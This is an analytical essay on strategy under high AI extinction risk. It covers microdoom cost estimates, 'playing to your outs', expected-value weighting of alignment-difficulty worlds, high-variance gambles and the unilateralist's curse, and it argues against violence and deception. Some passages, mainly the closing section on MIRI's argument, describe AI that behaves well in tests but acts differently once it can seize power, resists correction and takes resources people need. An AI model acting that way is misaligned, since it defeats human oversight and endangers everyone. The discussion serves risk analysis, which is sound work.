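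All three models start from an assumption about how much the whole field can reduce the risk, then divide that reduction among the people in the field. They can't show that a career averts even one microdoom, because the actual reduction could be much smaller than assumed, or the work could do harm.

Donors have begun to use similar units. *Introducing Impact List* describes a website that ranks 73 wealthy philanthropists by the expected effects of their donations. For unlikely or one-off events such as an AI catastrophe, the site uses a "cost per microprobability", the price of changing the event's probability by one in a million. A commenter gave the site's price for AI safety as $1.2 million, or about $150 per life saved in expectation, counting only people now alive. The site can also record harm, and it counts donations that advance AI capabilities as lives lost.

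The website's creator calls the estimates very approximate. AI models did most of the research behind them. The site doesn't distinguish the average effect of past donations from the effect of the next one, or account for the possibility that a donation replaces money someone else would have given.

A comment on *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* suggests that work to slow AI down could easily cost as little as $1 million per basis point, which is a hundredth of a percentage point or 100 microdooms. That is $10,000 per microdoom, 120 times cheaper than the website's figure for AI safety. Slowing AI down could be an unusually good investment, but the comment's figure is a guess and could be wrong by a factor of 120. Both figures are far below $40 million, so a donor who believed either would prefer AI safety to global health, but would learn much less about which AI safety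 project to support.

This may be why donors to AI safety have no equivalent of GiveWell, which can draw on randomized trials of malaria nets. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a discussion from September 2025, someone familiar with Longview Philanthropy's work said it advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates, but its method differs from GiveWell's.

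### Can anyone measure a bit?

To calculate how many bits a project added, someone would need to know the chance of survival with and without it. Nobody can observe either chance. Even if humanity survives, people won't be able to tell whether the project raised the chance from 1% to 2% or did nothing. Microdooms have the same problem.

Forecasts are a poor way to measure progress. If a panel's estimate of survival rose from 1% to 2% after a research result, the result might have caused the rise, but so might an election or a delay at an AI company. Forecasters could try to separate these causes by giving one estimate that assumes the result and another that doesn't. Both estimates would still be judgments that nobody could check against later events.

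The errors in these estimates are also large enough to hide the effect of all but a very successful project. Christiano's estimate wavers between 33% and 66% from day to day, a swing of about two bits with no change in the world. Colleagues can differ by more than that. When a MIRI employee surveyed AI safety researchers in 2021, the five respondents from MIRI put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, a range of 4.7 bits.

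People can observe steps that they expect to raise the odds of survival. Researchers can check whether a new method for detecting deception works on current models, and officials can check whether companies obey a law that requires outside testing. Converting such results into bits or microdooms makes assumptions explicit and may reveal a disagreement about what matters, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence.

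### The slogan

Many readers who accepted Yudkowsky's reasoning disliked the phrase "death with dignity". One replied that it amounted to giving up emotionally, and doubted that anyone would fight as hard for dignity as for survival. Another pointed out that people already associate the phrase with assisted dying. A patient who refuses resuscitation may be choosing a dignified death, but is not maximizing the chance of survival. Someone who understood "dignity" in this sense could conclude the opposite of what Yudkowsky intended.

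Other readers found the post useful. One wrote that it had helped convince them to work on alignment, because they could no longer assume that the experts had the problem under control. Another said they were going drinking. These readers chose to comment, so we can't tell from their comments which reaction was more common or how long it lasted. Yudkowsky's colleague thought that people differ and advised trying several attitudes and keeping whichever worked.

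In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts for the sake of argument that people should maximize the log-odds of survival. But he finds the phrase "dying with dignity" demotivating and depressing, and doubts that it would help him do so. He prefers "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games, where an out is an unlikely development that would still let a losing player win.

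## What does playing to one's outs involve, and how does it go wrong?

In a card game, playing to one's outs means choosing the move that wins if an unlikely card turns up, even if that move loses sooner when the card doesn't come. Ladish thinks people who expect an AI catastrophe should plan the same way. The main danger is that they will assume the unlikely event their plan depends on will happen, and then make several other convenient assumptions.

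### A losing hand

Ladish took the phrase from Magic: The Gathering, a game in which players use creatures and spells to reduce each other's life points to zero. Suppose a player is about to lose to an opponent who has 7 life points left. The player holds a spell that deals 4 damage, either to the opponent or to the opponent's best creature. Killing the creature would delay defeat long enough for the player to draw two more cards instead of one. Of the 40 cards left in the deck, only four could help, and each is a spell that deals 3 damage to the opponent.

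If the player kills the creature, even two of those spells would deal only 6 damage, so the player is certain to lose. If the player attacks the opponent instead, the opponent falls to 3 points and the player has a 4 in 40, or 10%, chance of winning with the next card.

*Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015), a strategy column from the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, describes a professional match in which Craig Jones faced a similar choice against Olivier Ruel. One commentator wanted Jones to use his spell to kill Ruel's best creature. Jones aimed it at Ruel instead, then drew the card that dealt the last 3 points of damage.

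The column argues that a player gives up nothing by playing to an out when it is the only way to win. If the needed card doesn't come, the player loses either way, so all that matters is being well placed if it does. This no longer holds if ordinary play might also win. Suppose the card comes in 10% of games, and preparing for it raises the chance of winning those games from 20% to 70%. That adds 5 percentage points to the overall chance of winning. But if ordinary play would win 6% of the other games, and preparing for the card gives up those wins, the overall chance falls by 5.4 points, which is more than the gain. StarCityGames' *Playing From Behind* accordingly advises players to look for a safer play first, and to rely on a long shot only when they are too far behind for anything else to work.

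Some positions have no outs. StarCityGames' *Winning Games You've Lost* describes a player whose only useful cards deal 3 damage each. The opponent has 8 points left and will win in two turns. The player needs three of those cards and has time to draw only two, so it makes sense to concede.

### From cards to AI

Ladish wrote that his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and that only the attitude differed. A good Magic player who is far behind knows that most of the ways the game could go end in defeat, but keeps looking for one that doesn't. Ladish thought people could keep that kind of hope without deceiving themselves about the odds.

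A Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, but nobody has a list of possible outs for AI. Ladish therefore expected that people might spend most of their time looking for outs, such as alignment methods that might work, extremely talented researchers, or policies that would buy time and weaken the race between developers. In the discussion under the post, he said he did not know of any outs himself. He was working on things that an out might require.

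One commenter thought this was a reason to prefer Yudkowsky's frame, because people who don't know how humanity could survive can still tell a careful plan from a careless one, just as a programmer who doesn't know where the bugs are can still tidy the code. They may notice the difference even when both plans seem to leave the chance of survival at zero. In practice the two frames often lead to the same work. Training good researchers, for example, is sensible general preparation and would also help with many possible outs.

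Another commenter had needed a period of mourning and acceptance but didn't find that mood useful for getting through a day's work. They suggested that people first absorb Yudkowsky's warnings and then think in terms of outs from day to day.

### Convenient assumptions

Yudkowsky had warned against assuming whatever a plan needs in order to work, a habit that Ladish's phrase might encourage. For example, a researcher might have a plan that can work only if superintelligence is at least fifteen years away. She thinks this is 20% likely, but assumes it because she believes humanity is doomed otherwise. She then finds that the plan also needs rival companies to share their safety research, and she assumes that too, for the same reason. After five such assumptions, each with an independent probability of 20%, the world she is planning for has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.032%.

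Even if the scheme were certain to work in that world, it would raise humanity's chance of survival by at most 0.032 percentage points. A modest project that added 0.1 points without needing any of the assumptions would do three times as much good.

Yudkowsky argued that if expected value could ever justify risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it only once. The researcher's first assumption has a 20% chance of being true, and each later one cuts the chance that all of them are true by four-fifths. People who reason like this rarely count their assumptions, because each new one feels as reasonable as the last. The limit of one is a rule of thumb, since two independent assumptions that are each 80% likely have a 64% chance of both being true, far higher than a single assumption at 20%.

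He also thought such schemes usually do harm because they take money and attention from work that would help in the world as it probably is and would better prepare people to use unexpected good luck.

Ladish answered that assuming a comfortable improbability differs from working on something that must succeed for humanity to survive. He expected any viable plan to need several things to go right. A person can reasonably work on one of them even if the others will probably fail.

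Suppose survival requires a reliable alignment method, a way for outsiders to check that companies use it, and an agreement that makes them use it. An engineer who works on the checks should plan for the case in which the other two succeed, because if either fails, humanity is lost whatever the engineer does. The engineer can do this without pretending that they will succeed. If the assumptions behind a wished-for scheme are false, however, humanity might still survive in some other way, which planning only for the scheme neglects.

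The engineer still has to take the unlikely conditions into account when deciding whether the work is worthwhile, because better checks add little to the chance of survival if the other two conditions will probably fail. The engineer could also be wrong that all three conditions are necessary, since it is easy to overlook other routes to survival.

### Objections from Ladish's readers

In a comment on Ladish's post, Joe Collman emphasized that last mistake. He warned readers not to assume that an apparent out is real, or that the outs they know about are a large share of those that exist. Someone who plays only to the known outs may ruin others without noticing. Another commenter went further and said nobody should play to their outs until they are extremely sure they know all of them. The commenter wanted to discard the phrase because that amounts to advice to learn more.

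Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find, but thought people were more likely to have no good plan than to pick the wrong one. A leading alignment researcher had just told him they were losing motivation because Yudkowsky constantly criticized plans. Collman replied that some people already count buying time as an out, and that it is easy to imagine terrible ways to do it.

A different reader doubted that the idea works for a large group. If a hundred people without shared leadership each play to their own outs, they may undermine each other. Those relying on AI systems to do alignment research may want more capable models, for instance, while those relying on a halt want companies to stop making them. But teams that study different methods rarely interfere with each other, and *Saturating the Difficulty Levels of Alignment* recommends that researchers spread themselves across solutions for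 easy and hard versions of the problem, because nobody knows how hard it is. The conflict arises when one group's plan makes another's less likely to work, so it helps to check for that before starting.

Several readers feared that people who believed they had only one chance left would do something rash or violent. Ladish had already written that most such plans are stupid and unlikely to work. One commenter replied that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a post like his could do net harm even if it misled very few people. Ladish granted this, but said people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. His example, Aum Shinrikyo, is only partly reassuring, because the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

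Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* describes a criminal complaint alleging that in April 2026 a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. The incident shows that somebody may act violently over AI, but not that talk of outs leads to violence.

Yudkowsky answers this fear more fully in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), where he argues that unlawful violence could not prevent the catastrophe, which would mean it is not an out. If an attack ruined one company, its rivals would buy the chips it would have used. If one researcher died, someone else would make the same sort of discovery a few months later. Closing down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. Desperation doesn't change this, he writes,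 just as a parent's certainty that a child has cancer doesn't make killing puppies a cure.

Another objection is that an out can be real but too small to justify the harm done by taking it. This problem doesn't arise in Magic, where any win is better than a loss, so a player should take the best available chance however small it is. A commenter pointed out that a drastic measure might be worth a great deal of pain if it improved humanity's chances by 2%, but not if it improved them by 0.02%. With 8 billion people alive, those improvements save 160 million and 1.6 million lives in expectation. If the measure caused an economic collapse that killed 10 million people, it would save lives on balance only in the first case, but a person who asks only "is this my best out?" would go ahead in both. Ladish's reply that most violent plans fail doesn't address this objection, because the measure in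 question might work.

### How much weight should each possible world get?

A better method is to weight every possible world by its probability times the difference that effort would make there. *Different senses of alignment by default* proposes almost the same rule, but also multiplies by the value of succeeding.

The rule is easiest to see with different levels of alignment difficulty. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* builds on Chris Olah's description of how his colleagues at Anthropic think about the problem, as a range of scenarios from very easy to impossible. Suppose a pessimist reduces this range to three worlds, with the invented probabilities below. Her overall chance of survival is 0.1 × 95% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.6 × 1%, or about 19%. The table shows what would happen if an effort doubled the odds of survival in each world.

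| If alignment is | Probability | Chance of survival | Gain from doubling the odds | Share of the expected gain | Share of the futures in which humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 10% | 95% | 2.4 points | 4% | 50% |
| middling | 30% | 30% | 16.2 points | 85% | 47% |
| very hard | 60% | 1% | 1.0 point | 10% | 3% |

The pessimist thinks the very hard world is twice as likely as the middling one, but the middling world accounts for about eight times as much of the expected gain. This result depends on how much the effort reduces risk in each world. If it instead removed a tenth of the risk in every world, the very hard world would account for 73% of the gain.

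The last column shows why it is a mistake to plan simply for the worlds in which humanity survives. In half of the surviving futures in the example, alignment was easy and humanity would almost certainly have survived without help. Ladish (2023) came close to making this mistake in *When you plan according to your AI timelines*. He put a 70% chance on AI more powerful than human civilization arriving within 20 years, but he planned around a date about 30 years away, his rough median arrival date for futures in which alignment succeeds. Jackson Wagner replied that he should concentrate on the futures in which humanity barely survives, for the same reason that a vote matters most in a close election. Ladish's approach does direct attention to what success would require. He thought that in more than 80% of successful futures people would have delayed such AI by at least five years, so he still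 considered the work urgent.

Weighting the worlds also differs from choosing one and pretending it is real. Suppose the pessimist can fund one of four projects, which would change the chance of survival by the following invented amounts, in percentage points.

| Project | If easy (10%) | If middling (30%) | If very hard (60%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help careless companies adopt existing methods | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
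| Improve existing methods | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Search for a fundamentally new method | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Build better tests of whether an AI is aligned | 1.5 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.41 |

Better tests are the best choice overall, although in each of the three worlds some other project would be better. Someone who pretended that alignment was very hard would fund the search for a new method, and someone who pretended it was moderately hard would improve existing methods. Both would also overestimate how much they were achieving.

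Pretending is more dangerous when a project can do harm. A drastic measure might add 4 points to the chance of survival if alignment is middling but subtract 20 if it is easy, perhaps by starting a war over a problem that companies were about to solve. If the middling case has a 30% chance and the easy case 10%, the expected effect is a loss of 0.8 points (1.2 − 2.0), but a person who planned only for the middling case would count it as a gain of 4. *Different senses of alignment by default* raises a similar concern that policies designed for a world in which alignment is intractable could do harm if it is tractable.

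Surviving may also be worth more in some scenarios than in others. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which Forethought calls a rough research note, estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2027, mainly because a faster transition is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands. At the top of that range, if the two scenarios were equally likely, someone who could reduce the risk by one point in the slower one would need to reduce it by more than 1.5 points in the faster one to do more good there. Nobody can measure the numbers that go into the rule, but writing them down at least prevents people from treating a 20% assumption as certain without noticing.

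### What people now name as outs

Yudkowsky's preferred out is an international halt. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* proposes that governments gather the specialized chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centers and allow their use only under international supervision. The halt would have to cover every country, since a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as dangerous as one built in California. Even if a halt succeeded, it would be only part of a route to safety, because people would still need a way to use the time. *New cause area*, an essay on human intelligence amplification, calls a pause the top priority but adds, "in the long run, you still need an out!"

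Alignment could also prove easier than pessimists fear. *Different senses of alignment by default* gives a little under 50% to the view that it is solvable with targeted research and plausible new policies, and substantial weight to the view that ordinary caution would be enough. Forethought suggests that current models may be easier to align than an AI trained from scratch to win strategy games, because they learn from human writing and so understand human values deeply. *Success without dignity* describes how humanity might avoid catastrophe largely by luck. Even then, people would have to stop others from deploying misaligned AI of roughly human ability, and keep their own systems aligned as those systems surpassed human ability. This out is unusual because people can't make the problem easier and can only make sure that every developer uses a simple method if one would work.

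Other people hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. Forethought points out that once an AI can do a job, funders can pay for as many copies as they can afford, without recruiting or training anyone. Ladish's 2023 post suggests that a limited AI, more capable than people in some areas but still willing to accept correction, could help negotiate for more time. Results so far are mixed. *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) reports that a system the alignment team at Arcadia Impact built to speed up its own research failed to do so, but revealed some of the ways automated research goes wrong. One team's tool is weak evidence about what the largest AI companies can do with their own models.

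A warning event is an accident bad enough to change policy but not bad enough to end human control. One commenter on Ladish's 2022 post imagined a fairly powerful AI causing highly publicized damage shortly before something much more dangerous arrived, which would give governments a slim chance to rein in research. But people may not react. A commenter in *lc's Shortform* complained that the press had mostly missed a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In France, the commenter wrote, a ban on social media for under-15s got the coverage instead. Coxon's resignation drew enormous attention without any accident, so attention may depend little on how much danger an event reveals. Anyone hoping to use a warning event needs proposals and contacts ready beforehand, and may have to persuade journalists that the event matters.

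The slowest of these outs is to make people more intelligent. A LessWrong *FAQ* by TsviBT from August 2026 argues for reprogenetics, which means choosing or changing the genes that children inherit. TsviBT thinks alignment is too hard for people with today's abilities, but that an exceptionally intelligent generation might solve it or find another way to avoid catastrophe. Very few people work on this, so one more could make an unusually large difference. The *FAQ* asks whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person in AI safety or the third working to speed up intelligence enhancement.

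Children enhanced through reprogenetics would need time to grow up. TsviBT accepts that reprogenetics is almost useless if human-level AI capable of taking over the world arrives within 15 years, but thinks nobody should be very confident that it will. Suppose that each year, until enhanced humans make the world safe, there is a 5% chance that such an AI arrives and causes a catastrophe. Making the world safe in 40 years instead of 50 then has a 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%, chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the annual risk is 10%, that chance is about 1%. If it is 30%, the chance is less than one in a million, because the catastrophe would almost certainly have happened long before the 40 years were up.

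Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years should therefore see little value in reprogenetics unless a halt comes first. If a halt did come first, and enhancement were humanity's only long-term out, finishing the work a year sooner would be worth as much as making the halt last a year longer. The *FAQ* presents only one side and leaves out ways more intelligent people could increase the risk, such as by building dangerous AI sooner.

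## Does a high baseline risk justify high-variance gambles?

A high-variance gamble is an action that makes both very good and very bad results more likely. Some people think humanity should take such gambles if an AI catastrophe is likely, as sports teams do when they are losing. This reasoning is sound in a game where one defeat is no worse than another, but it applies poorly to AI, mainly because the drastic schemes people propose tend to lower humanity's average prospects as well as widen the range of outcomes.

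### Why the losing side should take risks

Imagine that everything people do about AI adds up to a single score, and that humanity survives if the score is above a threshold *T*. Nobody knows the score in advance. The possible scores follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with an average of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ*, which measures how widely they spread. The chance of survival is then

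*P* = Φ((*μ* − *T*)/*σ*)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number.

If the average is two standard deviations below the threshold, humanity has a 2.3% chance of survival. A gamble that doubles the standard deviation without changing the average raises that chance to 15.9%, because the average is then only one new standard deviation below the threshold. But if the average starts one standard deviation above the threshold, the same gamble cuts the chance from 84% to 69%. The last column of the table shows how far the average would have to move, in original standard deviations, to cancel the gamble's effect.

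| Chance of survival | After doubling the spread | Change in the average that cancels the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 15.9% | −2.0 |
| 10% | 26% | −1.3 |
| 30% | 40% | −0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 60% | +0.5 |
| 84% | 69% | +1.0 |
| 90% | 74% | +1.3 |

In this model, the gamble makes sense only when the risk of catastrophe is above 50%, so someone who puts the risk at 90% should take it and someone who puts it at 10% should refuse. Extra variance alone can't raise the chance of survival above 50%, however much is added.

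Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, used essentially the same formula to work out how much expected score an underdog should give up for more variance. In one example, a basketball team makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots, against opponents who make 55% of their twos. Shooting only threes lowers the team's expected score by 10% but raises its variance (the square of the standard deviation) by about 90%. The team should switch to threes when it trails by more than about 0.39 points per remaining possession, or about 8 points with 20 possessions left. At smaller deficits the team will still probably lose, but switching would lower its chance of winning.

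Ice hockey coaches take a similar gamble when they pull the goalie, replacing him with an extra attacker late in a game. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, estimated from a season of professional games that this raises a team's chance of scoring in any ten seconds from 0.65% to 1.18%, and its opponents' from 0.65% to 2.58%. On average, the team falls further behind. But losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one, so they calculated that a team one goal down should pull its goalie with 5 minutes 40 seconds left. Coaches usually wait until the last minute or so. Zaman and Tan, in *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account*, cite a later version of the model in which higher scoring rates are used and the best time is 6 minutes 10 seconds before the end.

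### Bold play

In a 1965 book, the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who has to reach a target sum by placing even-money bets, such as red or black at roulette. Under a strategy called bold play, the gambler stakes everything each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, explains their result that no strategy gives a better chance of success than bold play when each bet is more likely to lose than to win.

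For example, a gambler might have $25 and need $100. An American roulette wheel lands on red 18 times in 38. If the gambler bets everything on red each time, two wins in a row are enough, and the chance of success is (18/38)², or 22%. A gambler who bets $1 at a time succeeds about once in 2,900 attempts, because the casino's small advantage accumulates over hundreds of spins.

When the bets are favorable and there is no deadline, caution works better. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) describes a gambler who has $100, wants $200 and wins 60% of bets. Staking everything at once succeeds 60% of the time, while betting $1 at a time is almost certain to succeed eventually. Even starting with $25 and a target of $100, the gambler would succeed more than 99.9% of the time by betting $1 at a time. But with time for only two bets, a gambler starting with $25 must stake everything on both,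 and succeeds 36% of the time.

Whether a high risk of AI catastrophe justifies a gamble depends on why survival looks unlikely. If ordinary work and politics make the situation worse every year, waiting lowers the chance of survival, and a gamble may be better. If ordinary work helps but superintelligence may arrive before it is finished, delaying superintelligence could help more than a desperate gamble.

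Sometimes nobody can move the deadline. When FedEx couldn't pay a $24,000 fuel bill, its founder, Frederick Smith, reportedly took the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, which kept FedEx going for another week. Stories like this make such gambles look better than they are, because founders who lost their last $5,000 the same way are less likely to appear in business histories.

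### Gambling for resurrection

Political leaders take desperate gambles too, and other people often suffer for them. Political scientists call it "gambling for resurrection" when a leader prolongs a losing war in the hope of a late victory. A leader who expects to be overthrown or killed after a modest defeat has little more to fear from a total one.

Prorok (2013), in *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War*, tested this idea on a sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010, comparing leaders whom people were likely to blame for the war, usually because they were in charge when it began, with successors who had no part in starting it. With other factors held at typical values, a war had a 14.3% chance of ending in a given year if neither side had a leader likely to be blamed, and a 4.8% chance if both did. Such leaders were also more likely than the others to finish with a major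 victory or a total defeat (68% against 19%) and less likely to make concessions (15% against 61%). Leaders who start wars may differ from their successors in other ways, so blame may not explain the whole gap.

The same incentive could exist in AI. The head of a failing company might make a fortune if a reckless launch works, and would have lost the company anyway if it doesn't. Everyone else would share the danger with little to gain. Someone who is old or ill and hopes superintelligence will cure them may likewise accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse. Bostrom extends this idea to everyone now alive when he compares superintelligence to risky surgery.

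### Gambles that lower the average

The threshold model assumed that the gamble leaves the average unchanged. When survival is very unlikely, a gamble can lower the average somewhat and still improve the chance of survival. If that chance is 2.3%, doubling the spread helps unless it also lowers the average by two standard deviations or more. But few actions would double the spread. If the chance of survival is 10%, a hasty scheme that widens the spread by a fifth and lowers the average by half a standard deviation reduces the chance to about 7%.

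Yudkowsky expects desperate schemes to work out worse than they look. In his 2022 post on dying with dignity, he pointed out that when rocket designers are badly wrong about something, the rocket usually explodes sooner rather than reaching its target on half the fuel. In a domain as complicated and untested as alignment, he wrote, a scheme that seems 40% likely to work has no chance in practice. This is a warning rather than a measurement, but hockey shows how much even a good gamble depends on accurate numbers. Asness and Brown found that if the extra attacker raised a team's scoring rate to 0.88% instead of 1.18%, the best time to pull the goalie would be about two and a half minutes from the end, less than half as early as with the higher rate. They estimated the rate from 2,206 minutes of play, and nobody has comparable data on superintelligence.

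This objection doesn't apply to every long shot. A foundation that backs an odd research idea with a 2% chance of a breakthrough usually loses only its money if the idea fails. Such bets can improve the average outcome as well as widen the range of outcomes, so they can make sense whether the risk of catastrophe is 10% or 90%.

### If the estimate is wrong

High-variance gambles improve the odds of survival only when the risk of catastrophe is above 50%, so a mistake about the risk can lead someone to take a gamble that makes survival less likely. Doubling the spread of outcomes raises the chance of survival to 26% if it is really 10%, but lowers it to 74% if it is really 90%. Hinton's two estimates of the risk, more than 50% and 10–20%, would lead to opposite decisions.

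A defender of gambling can answer that people should act on their best overall judgment, which includes their doubts. Someone who thinks a 10% estimate of survival is three times as likely to be correct as a 90% estimate would still expect the gamble to add 8 points (0.75 × 16 − 0.25 × 16).

But doubt also reduces how much the gamble can help. Much of the spread in a forecaster's beliefs comes from not knowing how hard alignment is, and no gamble changes how hard it is. If that ignorance accounts for 80% of the variance and the chance of survival is 10%, doubling the rest of the spread raises the chance to about 16%, compared with 26% if the gamble could double the whole spread.

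Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found betting strategies that are nearly optimal whatever the chance of winning each bet, so a gambler needn't lose much by not knowing the odds. One plausible reason is that a gambler who may stake any amount can learn the odds from a long series of tiny bets. Experiments on weaker AI systems are the closest equivalent to these bets, but they help only to the extent that superintelligence would behave in the same way.

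### Losing later options

Even when a gamble would improve the odds of survival, waiting can be better, because a gamble that destroys everything if it fails also removes the chance to benefit from later good news. Suppose there is a 25% chance that humanity's chance of survival will soon rise to 34% and a 75% chance that it will fall to 2%, which makes it 10% overall. A drastic gamble would make it 16%, whether people took the gamble now or later. Waiting, and gambling only if the outlook worsens, gives 0.25 × 34% + 0.75 × 16%, or 20.5%.

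Waiting has no such advantage if the gamble will soon be impossible, as advocates of drastic action often believe. Waiting is also less valuable if people can undo the gamble. Zaman and Tan calculated when a coach should pull the goalie if the team is one goal down and play restarts near the opponents' net. A coach who could put the goalie back within 20 seconds should pull him with 15 minutes left, while one who would need a minute should wait until about 9 minutes are left. Governments can lift a temporary restriction on AI that turns out to be a mistake, but nobody could count on recalling a superintelligence.

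### Outcomes worse than extinction

Unlike a hockey team, which can't do worse than lose, humanity could suffer a fate worse than extinction. For instance, an AI or a dictator might keep vast numbers of people in permanent misery. Writers on the subject call these s-risks, short for suffering risks.

The threshold model can include outcomes worse than extinction by adding a second, lower threshold. If this threshold is five standard deviations below the survival threshold, and the average is again two below survival, the chance of an outcome worse than extinction is about 0.1%. Doubling the spread raises the chance of survival by 13.6 points and the chance of an outcome worse than extinction by 6.5 points. Anyone who thinks the value of such an outcome is more than about twice as far below extinction as survival is above it should refuse the gamble, even though survival without it is only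 2.3% likely.

The position of the lower threshold is invented, and some gambles hardly affect it. Failed treaty negotiations probably leave the world much as it was. The danger is greater with schemes that give great power to one group, or to an AI that its developers only partly control.

### When many people gamble separately

Suppose a drastic action would lower humanity's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, and any of ten groups could take it alone. Each group estimates the effect honestly and independently, with errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points, and acts if its estimate is positive. Any one group has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 82%. The action happens if the most optimistic group favors it, however many others think it is harmful. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg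 call this the unilateralist's curse.

One remedy is for each group to hold back unless most of the others agree. If at least six of the ten had to favor the action, and their errors were independent, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 0.2%. A pessimist could reply that most people underestimate the danger for the same reasons, so a majority would also block necessary actions. That is a fair reason not to give AI companies a veto, but it doesn't support a plan that most other pessimists also reject.

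Separate gambles may also cancel out. If a hundred teams each determine 1% of the final score and gamble independently, the total varies only a tenth as much as it would if they all made the same bet, so people who wanted to raise the variance would have to coordinate.

Results don't always average out in this way. If one working alignment method is enough, and ten independent projects each have a 5% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. But if one failure is enough to kill everyone, and five companies each independently run a 20% risk of such a failure, the chance of catastrophe is about 67%. Many people gambling on research ideas is therefore much safer than many companies gambling on building superintelligence.

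### "Better us than them"

The most important decision people defend this way is a cautious AI developer's choice to race for superintelligence because others would do worse. Coxon said this was why Anthropic's staff were racing. The argument assumes that a careful winner would be safer than a careless one, so strictly speaking it is a case for improving humanity's average prospects rather than for more variance.

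Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 90% if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 60% if a cautious one does. By joining the race, the cautious company gets a 30% chance of winning. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 90%, or 81%, which is a large benefit. But adding a competitor may leave everyone with less time for safety work. If that raised the risk to 80% if the cautious company wins and 95% if a rival does, the overall risk would be 90.5%, slightly higher than if the cautious company had stayed out.

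A careful developer could do a great deal of good by winning the race if superintelligence is dangerous because most developers are careless, but much less if the danger is that nobody knows how to align it. If the risk is 85% when the cautious company wins and 90% when another does, joining the cautious company would reduce the overall risk by only 1.5 percentage points, even if it didn't speed anyone up. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence therefore weakens this defense of the company.

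The unilateralist's curse applies as well. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared what would happen if Google controlled the technology. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023, saying it would be a safer alternative. Some of these founders may have been right about their rivals, but each new company added a competitor to the race.

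Defenders reply that a careful company can do good without winning. It can study the most capable models, develop precautions that others copy and tell governments what to expect. These are real advantages, but a company might get most of them by staying a little behind the leader, which would put less pressure on other developers.

Some writers suggest that the first developer of a very powerful AI should use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, and they call this a pivotal act. This is a high-variance gamble. The developer would need the AI to be trustworthy as well as powerful, and most pessimists doubt anyone knows how to build one that is both. A foreign government that learned of the plan would also have a strong reason to race harder or attack first.

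### Why pessimists reject violence and deception

Yudkowsky rejects breaking the law and lying even though he puts the risk above 95%, which might seem to leave him nothing to lose. He argues that violence wouldn't work. He also thinks that if pessimists misled the public about how much hope there was, whether to keep people calm or to raise money, nobody would trust them when a real chance to cooperate appeared, and they wouldn't be able to trust each other either.

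In a discussion of Yudkowsky's 2022 post, one reader proposed several last-ditch measures, including mass propaganda, reversing progress in computer chips and implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of researchers' brains. Yudkowsky asked how likely it was that gaining another three to six years would save the world, and the reader conceded that the odds were low. Yudkowsky replied that the plan was then to do something bad and have almost everyone die anyway, and that it would damage the reputations of people preparing to use any unexpected good luck.

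The reader also thought unethical methods would be justified if they improved humanity's chances of survival by 1 in 100,000. As with a single researcher's career, side effects could easily cancel a benefit that small. A 1% risk of lowering the probability of survival by 0.1 percentage points would cancel it.

Another participant suspected that talk of unintended consequences can be an excuse. People who feel uncomfortable about breaking a rule may look for side effects only until they have found enough to reject the plan. This suspicion has some merit, since an argument that rests only on consequences would have to approve of violence or deception whenever they would really work.

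Yudkowsky doesn't rely on consequences alone. He wrote that his ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure", and he advised people who tend to overlook side effects to follow their ordinary sense of right and wrong instead of calculating. Keeping to such rules also helps pessimists negotiate with governments and companies, which would be foolish to share information with people who might lie to them or attack them in desperation.

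## Do very high estimates favor halting development over alignment research?

More alignment research and more time can reduce a high risk equally well, so the choice between research and a halt depends on why the risk is high and which of the two is easier to get. Yudkowsky and Soares spent years on alignment research and now campaign for a halt, but sharing their estimate of the risk is not enough reason to put a halt first.

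### The argument for stopping first

The argument in MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) rests on two premises, one of which is that alignment is hard. Engineers train a modern AI's neural network until it behaves well rather than designing its goals directly, and many different goals could lead to good behavior in training. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sugar and fat because those once signaled nutritious food, and people later invented junk food. Behavioral tests can't show which goals an AI has, because an AI with no chance of seizing power may act differently once it has one. Researchers would therefore have to succeed on the first critical try. If they failed, MIRI expects that the AI would resist correction and take resources that people need to live.

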